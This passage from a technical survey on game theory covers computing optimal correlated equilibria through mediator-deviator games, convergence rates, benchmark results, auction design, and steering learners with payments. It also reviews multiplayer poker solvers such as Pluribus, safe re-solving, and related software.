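- If it recommends (C, D), it gets 3.5·9 = 31.5 without a deviator. A deviator in the row driver's seat crashes and earns 0, and one in the column driver's seat earns 7, so the mediator loses 10.5 on average. The overall average is again 10.5.
- If it recommends (D, D), everybody always earns 0.

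If the deviator always dares, the mediator therefore scores at most 10.5, whatever plan it uses. An equilibrium scores at least its own welfare against any deviator, so no correlated equilibrium of Chicken can have welfare above 10.5. When a solver finds optimal strategies for both sides, the deviator's strategy proves that the mediator's plan is optimal.

In larger games, both sides can use CFR or another regret minimiser. For an EFCE, the mediator's plans are flows through the correlation DAG, and CFR runs a small learner at each of the mediator's choices. One round takes time proportional to the number of edges in the DAG, which can be exponentially large, so the zero-sum form doesn't remove the NP-hardness.

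### Rates of convergence

Nobody knows λ* in advance, so Zhang and colleagues let λ grow with the number of rounds T. Let R be the sum of the two sides' regrets. They proved that the mediator's average plan satisfies

shortfall in W ≤ R/T

largest gain from deviating ≤ (range of W)/λ + R/(λT)

A larger λ lowers the gain from deviating but widens the range of payoffs, so R grows like λ√T. The shortfall is then about λ/√T, and the gain from deviating is about 1/λ + 1/√T. Choosing λ = T^(1/4) makes both shrink like T^(−1/4).

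Optimistic learners, which predict the next payoff, converge faster. Their total regret stays below a fixed multiple of λ however long they play, so setting λ = √T makes both errors shrink like T^(−1/2). If all constants were 1, reaching an error of 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds at this rate, compared with 100 million at T^(−1/4).

A solver that knew λ* could fix a larger λ. The total gain from deviating would then be at most (R/T)/(λ − λ*), and ordinary learners would reach the T^(−1/2) rate. Both results are for the best equilibrium, whereas the faster rates for trigger-regret learners are for an arbitrary one.

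These guarantees apply to the average of the mediator's plans over all rounds. Zhang and colleagues also proved last-iterate convergence, in which the mediator's current plan approaches the set of optimal equilibria, at a rate of T^(−1/4). A mediator's plan can correlate the players' actions within a single round, whereas independent learners' strategies in any one round are uncorrelated. If those strategies converged, they would have to form an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is believed to be hard to compute, so independent learners can't match this result in general.

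### A target value instead of a price

The second version returns to the idea of a welfare threshold τ, which Farina and colleagues had stated for correlated equilibria in 2019 without analysing it. Zhang and colleagues extended it to the whole family of concepts and proved a guarantee. The deviator now divides a total weight of 1 among n + 1 complaints. One is that the objective falls short of τ, and the others are that a particular player can gain by deviating. The game is

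max over μ, min over w and x of w₀·(W(μ) − τ) − Σ wᵢ·gᵢ(μ, xᵢ)

The zero-sum game has value zero if some equilibrium reaches a welfare of τ, and a negative value otherwise. In Chicken with τ = 11, the mediator does best with p = 0.2. Welfare is then 10.8, which is 0.2 below τ, and each driver can gain 0.2 by disobeying. The game's value is −0.2, so no equilibrium reaches a welfare of 11.

A solver finds the best value by binary search, halving the range of possible values of τ with each run. In Chicken, 11 runs narrow the range from 0 to 12 to a width of less than 0.01. Each run must be accurate, because for τ slightly above 10.5 the value of the game is only −0.4·(τ − 10.5). At τ = 10.6 the value is −0.04, so an error of 0.04 could make it look like zero. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the solver is accurate to ε, the search returns an ε-equilibrium whose objective is at most 2ε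 below the best.

The advantage of the threshold version is that its payoffs always lie between −2 and 2. With two players and λ fixed at 25, they can range from −100 to 102. CFR on an explicit game tree can reach high enough precision to handle that range, but deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, is much less precise. An error of 1% of the range would be just over 2, which is more than the entire range of the mediator's objective, compared with 0.04 in the threshold version.

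### The comparison on 23 games

Zhang and colleagues compared learning with the linear program of Zhang and Sandholm on 23 benchmark games, using five main equilibrium concepts and a time limit of one hour. They maximised welfare in the general-sum games and Player 1's payoff in the zero-sum ones. The table gives their times for computing the best EFCE in some of these games. Precision is relative to each game's payoff range, and the linear program's times are from the runs at 1% precision.

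| Game | Nodes | Linear program | Learning, 1% | Learning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 players, 5 ranks | 1,501 | 57 s | 0.55 s | 2.99 s |
| Leduc, 3 players, 3 ranks, 3 suits | 12,688 | 21 min 25 s | 6.84 s | 22.31 s |
| Battleship, 3×2, 3 shots | 254,239 | 3 min 40 s | 44.87 s | 1 min 28 s |
| Battleship, 3×2, 4 shots | 1,420,639 | Over 1 h | 10 min 48 s | Over 1 h |
| Sheriff, limit 20, bribes up to 5, 4 rounds | 712,552 | Over 1 h | 3 min 34 s | 9 min 2 s |
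| Bridge endgame, all cards visible | 910,737 | Over 1 h | 13.46 s | 26.28 s |
| Ride-sharing, first map, 3 steps | 6,274 | Over 1 h | 23.37 s | 2 min 28 s |
| Ride-sharing, second map, 3 steps | 6,238 | Over 1 h | Over 1 h | Over 1 h |
| Liar's Dice, 3 players, 3-sided dice | 27,622 | Over 1 h | Over 1 h | Over 1 h |

At 1% precision, learning with a fixed Lagrange multiplier found the best EFCE in 18 of the 23 games, and the linear program found it in 14. Both ran out of time on five games. Learning with a binary search over the multiplier was usually two to four times slower than with a fixed one in the larger three-player games, but the results were mixed in the two-player games. On four-shot Battleship, for example, the binary search was faster, taking 8 minutes 12 seconds.

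The learning times are the best that Zhang and colleagues obtained for each game. They tried two variants of CFR, each with four step sizes for a separate learner that adjusted λ during the run. In the table's Sheriff game, one variant finished in three and a half minutes, while the other ran out of time with every step size. Someone facing a new game would have to try several settings or run them in parallel, which would reduce learning's advantage on games such as three-shot Battleship but probably not reverse the result on Leduc, where the linear program took almost 190 times as long.

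Zhang and colleagues write that the results don't change qualitatively at 0.1% precision. That is true for most games, but learning no longer finished four-shot Battleship within the hour. For communication equilibria in one small Sheriff game, learning was faster than the linear program at 1% precision (60 seconds against 93) but much slower at 0.1% (about ten minutes against two).

They also call learning "by far the most scalable technique available today". The ride-sharing game on the second map is an exception, because two-sided column generation had solved it in 6 minutes 35 seconds. Liar's Dice and the ride-sharing games are small, but the players' private information makes the mediator's graph huge. The ride-sharing game on the first map has 6,274 nodes, and its graph has 124 million edges. Learning handles such a graph better than a linear program, but still requires building it.

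### Letting the mediator pass on information

For the same ride-sharing game, the mediator's graph has only 1.6 million edges under a communication equilibrium and 19,160 under a full-certification equilibrium. The next table compares the best welfare and the time needed to find it, using Zhang and Sandholm's results. The Sheriff games have a cargo limit of 10 and three rounds of bargaining, and the ride-sharing games have three steps.

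| Game | EFCE | Full certification | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff, bribes up to 2 | 10.00 (0.65 s) | 10.00 (0.46 s) | 0.82 (1 min 13 s) |
| Sheriff, bribes up to 3 | 15.00 (2.46 s) | 15.00 (1.78 s) | 0.82 (17 min 7 s) |
| Ride-sharing, first map | 9.37 (12 min 31 s) | 9.62 (0.16 s) | 9.59 (3 min 9 s) |
| Ride-sharing, second map | 10.79 (6 min 35 s) | 11.49 (0.19 s) | 11.46 (7 min 43 s) |

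Communication helps the drivers because the mediator can tell one driver what it has learned from the other. It hurts in Sheriff, but only if the Smuggler can lie about the cargo.

Worst-case complexity predicted little about the measured running times on small games. Communication equilibria are often the slowest to compute, although their linear program has polynomial size and finding the best EFCE is NP-hard in games with chance moves, such as ride-sharing. The communication program must cover every false report a player could make, so its size grows roughly with the square of the game's size. The full-certification program grows almost in proportion to the game, and it took about two seconds to solve for a ride-sharing game with 229,888 leaves, on which the EFCE computation ran out of memory.

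Zhang and Sandholm also let the mediator pay the players, and subtracted the payments from welfare. They assumed that the mediator learns whether a player was honest before paying. In the Sheriff game with bribes up to 2, this raised the value of the best communication equilibrium from 0.82 to 42. That value is consistent with a plan in which the Smuggler carries ten items worth 50 in total and pays a bribe of 2, and the mediator pays the Sheriff another 8 to match the 10 that an inspection would earn. Subtracting the 8 from 50 leaves 42.

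### Designing an auction

An auctioneer who collects bids and then decides who wins and what they pay is a mediator with perfect recall. If the objective is revenue, the best communication equilibrium is the auction that earns the most among those that give bidders no reason to lie.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the sale of two items, one after the other, to two bidders. Each bidder has a total budget of 1 across both rounds and draws a value for each item from 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Budgets complicate the problem because money spent in the first round is not available in the second. The researchers ran CFR+ (CFR with regret matching plus) for 10,000 iterations with λ fixed at 25.

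Second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, are a natural comparison because honest bidding is optimal when there is one item and no budget. With two rounds and a budget, bidders could usually gain by lying, with or without a minimum price. The computed auction removed the incentive to lie and still earned more than any second-price auction in the comparison. A first-price auction would have earned more if bidders had been honest, but they would have bid below their true values.

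The computed auction gives an item away for free 8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that this seemingly irrational choice can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier, which increases competition. Economists had independently found the same technique when designing such auctions by hand.

For larger auctions, Zhang and colleagues combined the threshold version with policy space response oracles (PSRO), a method that keeps a list of strategies for each side. PSRO solves the game restricted to these lists, trains a neural network to play a best reply to the solution, adds the network to the list and repeats. On the two-round auction, it reproduced the results of CFR+ with a small error. It failed with the fixed-price version, which they attribute to the large range of payoffs.

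They then ran it on an auction with four rounds and six possible values per item, which was too large for the tabular method. The revenue was about 1.1, and no second-price auction earned more than 1. This result is less certain than the one for the smaller auction, because a trained network may fail to find the bidders' most profitable lie, which would make the auction look harder to exploit than it is.

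### Steering independent learners

In all these computations, the solver controls every player. A platform that deals with real users or other companies' software can't do that, so its plan works only if they choose to follow it. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) studied a mediator who can only give advice and make payments. The players may use any learning algorithm whose average regret, with payments included, goes to zero. The mediator wants play to approach a chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round also goes to zero.

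Suppose a one-shot game has payoffs between 0 and 1, and the target equilibrium gives each player one fixed action. The mediator pays only players who choose their target action. Each of them gets a small bonus α, plus 1 if any other player deviates from the target. If everybody else follows the target, a player who deviates gains nothing in the game, because the target is an equilibrium, and loses the bonus. If somebody else deviates, following the target earns at least 1 + α, and any other action earns at most 1. The target action is therefore better by at least α whatever the others do.

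A player with total regret R over T rounds can then deviate in at most a fraction R/(αT) of the rounds. The mediator pays the large part of the payment, the 1, only in those rounds, so the average payment is at most about α + nR/(αT). If regret grows like √T, choosing α = T^(−1/4) makes both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like T^(−1/4).

The total budget must still grow with the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues give a coordination game whose players stay at a bad equilibrium unless the payments make it unstable. In each round when they leave it, the mediator pays more than 1/2 in total, so a fixed budget B lasts for at most about 2B such rounds. The players then return to the bad equilibrium, and their average regret still goes to zero.

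To reach some randomised equilibria, the mediator must give players advice as well as payments. In one example, two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 otherwise, and the mediator wants the equilibrium with the lowest welfare, in which both choose at random. No payment scheme whose average payment shrinks to zero is guaranteed to lead learners there without advice. If the mediator gives advice, following it is a single pure strategy in the mediator-augmented game, so the mediator can steer players to any EFCE. In the signalling game, for example, ordinary learners end up with payoffs of (0, 6), but a mediator could steer them to the coin-flipping plan, which gives (3.5, 6.5).

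In a game tree, the result depends on what the mediator sees. If it sees the players' full strategies, the T^(−1/4) rate still holds. The mediator can pay each player the difference between what their strategy earned and what it would have earned against obedient opponents, plus a top-up that keeps the payment from being negative. Each player then has the same incentives as if everyone else obeyed.

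A mediator that sees only how each play of the game went can pay α to every player when all obey, and a larger amount P to the obedient players when somebody doesn't. Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed cap on these payments works for all games. In their example, the mediator wants players who currently hunt hares alone to hunt a stag together. It has only one moment at which it could reward a lone stag hunter without also having to pay in the good equilibrium, and that moment comes up so rarely that the reward must grow with the number of players. If P grows like T^(1/8) over T rounds, steering works, but the guaranteed rate is only T^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

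The theoretical settings were too extreme to be practical, so in their experiments with CFR+ players, Zhang and colleagues kept P constant and adjusted α during play. They computed the best equilibrium beforehand with a linear program and started the payments after ten rounds. In most games, a P of 8 or less was enough to bring the players to the exact equilibrium after finitely many rounds.

The mediator can also look for the best equilibrium while it steers. It runs its own regret minimiser on the fixed-price game, with the real players in the role of the deviator. If the mediator sees full strategies, the average payments, the distance from obedient play and the shortfall in the mediator's objective all shrink at a rate of T^(−1/6). Zhang and colleagues left open whether this is possible in game trees when the mediator sees only the play.

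All these methods require the mediator to know the players' payoffs, but a platform rarely knows them. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows how a mediator can use payments and signals to infer the payoffs of players who minimise regret. Yorulmaz and Başar combine such inference with steering towards the best EFCE, using a mediator that sees only the outcome of each play. Their algorithm alternates between learning differences in the players' payoffs, solving the fixed-price problem and steering. With high probability, the distance from obedient play and the shortfall in the mediator's objective shrink like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and the average payments like T^(−1/8).

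## How far do these methods reach in poker and other large games?

Regret minimisation is best known for its success in poker, but the programs that beat professional players do not compute correlated equilibria. Correlation has no benefit in the two-player game. One player wins what the other loses, so any correlation that helped one player would give the other a reason to ignore the mediator. CFR's separate average strategies already approach a Nash equilibrium, and a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players alternate seats.

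Two-player solvers are still getting faster. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) converts the game tree into flat arrays with a fixed layout, so a graphics processor can run each full iteration with a single launch. On a late stage of a no-limit Texas hold'em hand with 83,040 information sets, an iteration takes about 0.4 milliseconds. Across eight games, the method was 30 to 80 times faster than the best earlier version of CFR on the same processor.

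### Pluribus

With more than two players, CFR in general guarantees only that the joint record of play approaches an NFCCE. A program that plays one seat at a poker table can't use that record, because it doesn't control the other players. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm nevertheless used CFR to build Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*).

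They aimed for a program that consistently beats people rather than for any particular equilibrium, partly because a Nash equilibrium may be useless to a single player. In the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every Nash equilibrium spaces the players evenly, but there are infinitely many ways to do this. If each player computes a different one, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

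Pluribus learned its basic strategy, the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself with a version of CFR that samples hands. Brown and Sandholm shrank the game by grouping similar hands and allowing only 1 to 14 bet sizes at each decision. The computation took eight days on a 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices.

Pluribus usually follows the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds. Later, it re-solves its current situation in finer detail, which takes between 1 and 33 seconds. The search stops before the end of the hand, so it must assume how play continues. Assuming a single fixed continuation would make some exploitable strategies look good. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy against an opponent who always answers at random. Pluribus therefore lets each player choose among four continuations: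 the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.

Brown and Sandholm tested it in two formats, against players who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The win rates are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, after a statistical correction that removes some of the luck.

| Format | Opponents | Hands | Win rate | Standard error | p-value |
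|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five humans | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one human | Two professionals, playing separately | 5,000 each | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

Both p-values come from one-sided tests, and a two-sided test would put the first at about 0.056. The two experiments together are stronger evidence than either alone. The format with five humans is the harder test of self-play, because Pluribus had trained only against itself and all five of its opponents were human.

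In the other format, five copies of Pluribus played at the same table, which could have given them an unfair advantage if they had colluded. They could not do so deliberately, because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents or know who they are.

### Why separate strategies work in multiplayer poker

CFR's guarantee does not explain Pluribus's success, because the players' average strategies need not form any kind of equilibrium when played independently. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, suggest an explanation based on polymatrix games, in which each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games, one against each opponent. If all the players' payoffs also add up to a constant, the players can reach an equilibrium without the mediator.

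The argument starts with a plan for n players in which player i earns Uᵢ and no player can gain more than ε by ignoring the mediator from the start. Each player then plays their own average strategy independently.

1. A player who deviates earns a sum of payoffs, and each depends on only one opponent's average strategy. Correlation among the opponents makes no difference, so player i still earns at most Uᵢ + ε by deviating.
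2. A player's own average strategy is one possible deviation, so every player j now earns at most Uⱼ + ε.
3. The total has not changed, so if the other n − 1 players have gained at most ε each, player i has lost at most (n − 1)ε.
4. Player i can therefore gain at most nε by deviating, and the average strategies form an nε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

Most games are not exactly polymatrix. If every payoff in an n-player game is within δ of the corresponding payoff in some constant-sum polymatrix game, the average strategies from an exact NFCCE form an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of at most 2(n + 1)δ, or 8δ for three players.

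A game can also be polymatrix once its dominated actions are removed. In MacQueen and Wright's game Bad Card, a dealer gives one of three players a bad card and the others good cards. A player who stays in with the bad card wins only if both others fold. This outcome depends on two opponents at once, so no sum of two-player payoffs can reproduce it. But folding a good card is always a mistake, and without that action the game is exactly constant-sum polymatrix. CFR plays such dominated actions less and less often.

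To test the idea on three-player Leduc poker, MacQueen and Wright ran CFR+ from 30 random starting points and searched for a polymatrix game that matched Leduc on the resulting strategies. They repeated this 30 times, and the average error δ was 0.009. In their runs, CFR+ always came within 0.013 of a Nash equilibrium, and CFR within 0.017. A 2010 study had reported 0.130 for CFR.

A Nash equilibrium still doesn't protect a player when several opponents change strategy. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, players 1 and 2 each choose whether to attack each other or player 0, who can defend or relax. If 1 and 2 attack each other and 0 relaxes, nobody can gain by deviating alone. But if both switch to attacking player 0, that player faces two attacks with no defence. MacQueen and Wright therefore also require the strategies to be close to equilibrium in each two-player game, with an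 error of at most γ. A player then loses at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ when the others switch strategies.

In Leduc, γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. The measured losses were on average about 2.5 times smaller than the bounds. The bounds apply when the opponents have also learned with CFR+, not when they can play any strategy. In a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players trained separately develop incompatible conventions, γ and δ were much higher.

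MacQueen and Wright conjecture that multiplayer Texas hold'em resembles Leduc in this respect. Hold'em is too large for them to check directly, so the Leduc results support the explanation of Pluribus's success but do not prove it.

### Training a regret minimiser to avoid correlation

Sychrovský and colleagues try to remove the correlation that prevents CFR's average strategies from forming a Nash equilibrium. They use a version of predictive regret matching in which a neural network predicts the next regret. The algorithm still minimises regret as long as the predictions are bounded, so researchers can train the network for another purpose without losing the NFCCE guarantee.

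They train it to make a measure of correlation small:

I = Σ d(z)·ln[d(z)/m(z)]

The sum runs over the leaves z of the game. Here d(z) is the average probability of reaching z over the rounds, and m(z) is the probability of reaching z when each player independently uses their average strategy. If the rounds contain no correlation, I is zero. In the Chicken equilibrium with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, where each driver yields three quarters of the time, I is about 0.085.

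If M is the largest payoff in absolute value, the average strategies are then within

2M·√(2I)

of a Nash equilibrium, plus an error that shrinks like 1/√T. Two distributions whose divergence is I give expected payoffs at most M√(2I) apart. The factor of 2 appears because this error can affect both what a player earns by obeying and what they earn by deviating. The bound is loose. In Chicken it is about 5.8, while the most a driver can actually gain is 0.19.

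The table shows how often several methods came close to a Nash equilibrium in two families of two-player games. The first is variations on Shapley's game, in which ordinary CFR often fails. The second is Leduc poker games in which tied players get back only part of their bets, so the payoffs no longer add up to zero.

| Method | Shapley, within 0.001 | Shapley, within 0.00001 | Leduc, within 0.001 | Leduc, within 0.00001 |
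|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Predictive CFR+ | 2% | 0% | 87% | 16% |
| Multiplicative weights | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained network | 100% | 14% | 73% | 73% |
| Trained network, with negative totals reset | 100% | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Sychrovský and colleagues write that none of the earlier algorithms reliably finds the Nash equilibrium in the Shapley games. This is true at the highest precision, though multiplicative weights came within 0.001 of equilibrium in every Shapley game. None of the ordinary methods did well on both families of games.

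A network trained on three-player Leduc itself came within 0.001 of a Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.004 for CFR+, the best ordinary method. Updating the players in turn made the ordinary algorithms four to six times more accurate, which may partly explain why earlier studies of this game disagreed.

Training needs a lot of memory, and for the sequential games it took about ten hours on one processor. The trained networks also don't transfer well. A network trained on Shapley games with a positive change to one payoff did not find equilibria when the change was negative.

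### Solving for a Nash equilibrium directly

Other methods don't use regret. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote the conditions for a Nash equilibrium as equations with products of two variables and gave them to a solver that guarantees a global solution. After he removed dominated actions, the solver took under 2.5 seconds to solve three-player Kuhn poker with four cards. The only method in the game theory package Gambit that solved the game took over 40 seconds and was less accurate.

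An improved version later solved the full four-card game in 1.1 seconds but failed on the five-card game after eight hours. For these larger games, Ganzfried's *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) adds up what each player could gain by deviating and lowers the sum step by step, moving the strategies back to the nearest valid ones after each step.

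With five cards, CFR did very well for several hundred rounds but then got worse, while the new method improved steadily. With six cards, CFR did better than the new method throughout the 20,000 rounds, as did fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly plays a best reply to the others' average strategies. Ganzfried got the best results by running 1,000 rounds of fictitious play and then switching to the new method, which brought the largest gain from deviating well below 0.0001.

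The six-card game has only 24 information sets per player. For a game the size of Texas hold'em, CFR with abstraction is still the practical choice.

### Safe re-solving with several players

Search during play, as in Pluribus, can make a strategy worse. In two-player zero-sum games, solvers can re-solve part of the game in a way that is guaranteed not to make the strategy easier to exploit, but this guarantee relies on one player's gain being the other's loss.

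*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses a small game to show what can go wrong with three players. Player 1 has two moves. With the first, everybody gets 0. With the second, player 1 still gets 0, but player 2 loses 1 to player 3 unless player 2 leaves the game. Player 1 can switch to the second move without losing anything, but this gives player 2 a reason to change strategy, so the players are no longer in equilibrium.

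Li and Huang proved that when one player re-solves a subgame (here, a self-contained part of the game tree), the largest gain from deviating rises by at most the sum of four terms:

- what the re-solving player could already have gained inside the subgame against the blueprint;
- the solver's error;
- how much more the opponents can earn inside the subgame by best replies than under the blueprint;
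- the possible change in the players' total payoff, which is zero in poker if the house takes no cut.

As a check, a solver can compute the bound's terms after re-solving and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high. Standard re-solving raised the largest gain from deviating by more than 0.02 antes in 29% of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 2% in three-player Leduc. The check rejected all of these harmful updates and accepted 41% of all updates in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn, the check took about 27 seconds, while re-solving took 170 minutes.

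Li and Huang suggest that systems such as Pluribus could use the check. But the theorem covers only searches that continue to the end of the game, and Pluribus's search usually stops earlier. Li and Huang describe extending the theorem to searches that stop early as the main open problem.

### A poker table has no mediator

An EFCE would not solve Pluribus's problem. It requires a mediator to draw a joint plan and privately recommend moves to each player, but poker has no mediator and its rules forbid players to coordinate. If one player plays their part of the plan alone, the equilibrium conditions no longer apply, because they assume that everyone else follows the mediator.

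A mediator also cannot increase the players' total winnings, because poker without a house cut is constant-sum. Correlation can only move money from one player to another, and a poker room would be right to treat such coordination as cheating.

Part of the objection applies to Nash equilibrium too. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* that neither concept determines what a single player should do in general games, because the players still have to agree on which equilibrium to play. Nash equilibrium has the advantage that the players need no further coordination once they have agreed.

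The best reply to the objection is that some situations do have a mediator. Marris and colleagues give the example of a traffic crossing, which works like the game of Chicken. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, both drivers wait in 100 cases out of 121 and crash in one. A traffic light that always lets one driver through, chosen at random, avoids crashes.

The same reasoning applies to auctions and bargaining on a platform. Analysts who only want to know the range of possible payoffs don't need a mediator. In these cases, the obstacle to using an EFCE is the size of the plan.

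### Re-solving a correlation plan during play

The mediator can reduce computation by planning in detail only for the part of the game that the players reach. *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Ling and Fang, 2022) adapts re-solving from poker to do this for two-player games without chance moves. The mediator starts with a rough correlation plan. When play enters a subgame, it computes better recommendations for that subgame only and uses them until the end of the game.

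This works because no play of the game can pass through two separate subgames, so a move in one never forms a relevant pair with a move in another. The entries of the correlation plan therefore split into independent blocks, one for the moves before any subgame and one for each subgame.

Ling and Fang use a version of the signalling game in which the sender picks its own type, so there are no chance moves. The sender has seven sequences and the receiver has five, so the plan has 35 entries. Seven of them describe the sender's moves alone. After signal X, the mediator must recompute only the 14 entries that involve the receiver's answers to X and can ignore the 14 for Y.

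The new recommendations must not make disobedience more attractive earlier in the game. For example, a bad sender deciding whether to copy the good type's signal cares how the receiver will answer, so the mediator can't simply choose the answers with the highest welfare. Ling and Fang give two methods that guarantee the new plan is no worse than the old one. One modifies the linear program of von Stengel and Forges, and the other uses the regret minimiser built from scaled extensions.

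Players must also trust the procedure, since the mediator no longer announces a complete plan. Ling and Fang suggest that the mediator publish the algorithm instead. Rational players can then work out that obeying the mediator is in their interest.

The saving from re-solving matters most for games with very large plans, such as Battleship on a 3×2 grid. In experiments on benchmark games, re-solving scales better than computing the whole plan. But it still needs a blueprint for the whole game, even if that is only a formula that multiplies two independent strategies. The experiments also cover only two-player games without chance moves, which excludes poker and most auctions.

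### Growing a list of policies

Marris and colleagues avoid writing down a plan for the whole game tree. Their method, joint policy-space response oracles (JPSRO), extends PSRO, the list-based method that Zhang and colleagues used for auctions. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate the players' average payoffs for every combination of policies on the lists.
2. Compute a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the resulting payoff table.
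3. For each player, find a best reply to the mixture of joint policies in that equilibrium.
4. Add the replies to the lists, and stop when none of them earns more than obeying.

If step 2 uses a correlated equilibrium, a player who hears a recommended policy can adjust to it, so step 3 has to look for a separate reply to each recommendation.

The method provably converges to an NFCE or an NFCCE, not to an EFCE. Marris and colleagues consider this an advantage because the mediator has to communicate only once, before play starts. Compared with an EFCE, however, an NFCE can have lower welfare, as in the signalling game, and an NFCCE can give weaker protection against disobedience.

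Step 2 also has to choose among many equilibria. Maximising welfare doesn't always settle the choice, since in constant-sum games all equilibria have the same welfare. Marris and colleagues choose the equilibrium that maximises

1 − Σ σ(a)²

where σ(a) is the probability of the joint action a. This measure, the Gini impurity, is larger when the probability is more spread out. It always picks a single equilibrium, and a standard quadratic program can find it.

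They report convergence on games with several players and general payoffs, including small ones such as three-player Kuhn poker and Sheriff. In principle, step 3 could use deep reinforcement learning on much larger games, but they left this to future work. The payoff table is another limit, since 50 policies for each of three players give 125,000 combinations to estimate, and there is no guarantee that a short list of policies is enough.

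### Deep learning with a regret penalty

*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) uses deep learning throughout. Each agent has a neural network that chooses its actions. During training, a central network called the critic uses all the agents' actions to predict how much each agent would gain by swapping its action for another. The agents maximise their total reward while keeping the predicted gains below a threshold. Each agent has a multiplier that rises when its predicted gain is too high, much like the penalty λ on disobedience in the zero-sum version of the search for an optimal equilibrium.

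Their largest test was Harvest, a simulated orchard in which apples grow back faster when more unpicked apples are nearby. Agents who pick everything at once ruin the orchard for everybody. Over five training runs, their method earned a total reward of 134, compared with 117 for MAPPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. MAPPO's agents divided their reward more equally. On an index that combines total reward and equality, their method scored 99.4 and MAPPO 95.5, a difference well within the variation between MAPPO's runs.

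This is a much richer environment than any benchmark for exact EFCE solvers, but the evidence that the agents reach a correlated equilibrium is weak. The critic tests only changes to a single action, after which the agent returns to its usual behaviour. This test is closer to the agent-form correlated equilibrium than to the EFCE, where a player can change every later move. The critic also supplies the regret measurements, so an error in the network would affect both the training and the test. After training, each agent acts on its own observations without a mediator.

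The smaller tests raise the same doubt. Lee and colleagues report that their agents learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma of 25 rounds. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, so players who know when the game ends will defect in the last round, then in the one before, and so on back to the first. Cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for such players, correlated or otherwise. This argument may not apply to the agents, who may not be able to tell which round it is, but the result is still better evidence of high welfare than of equilibrium.

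### Software

Most public software for game trees is built for two-player zero-sum games. OpenSpiel is the field's reference library, and many of the multiplayer studies, including MacQueen and Wright's, use it. Its versions of CFR are designed for readability and a wide choice of games rather than speed. It also implements JPSRO and extensive-form regret minimisation, which covers trigger deviations. LiteEFG is a faster library that translates a game into a graph and runs it in C++ on one thread. Gambit concentrates on Nash equilibria.

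Li and Huang's GPU-CFR is 14 to 258 times faster than LiteEFG on the four largest games they tested. It accepts only two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, so it cannot run trigger-regret learners on a general game. But the game between a mediator and a hidden deviator meets these conditions when the mediator remembers every report, as in a communication equilibrium, so a solver of this kind could in principle compute the mediator's optimal plan. For an EFCE, the solver would have to work on the correlation DAG, where a position can have several predecessors, but GPU-CFR's fast updates rely on each position having only one.
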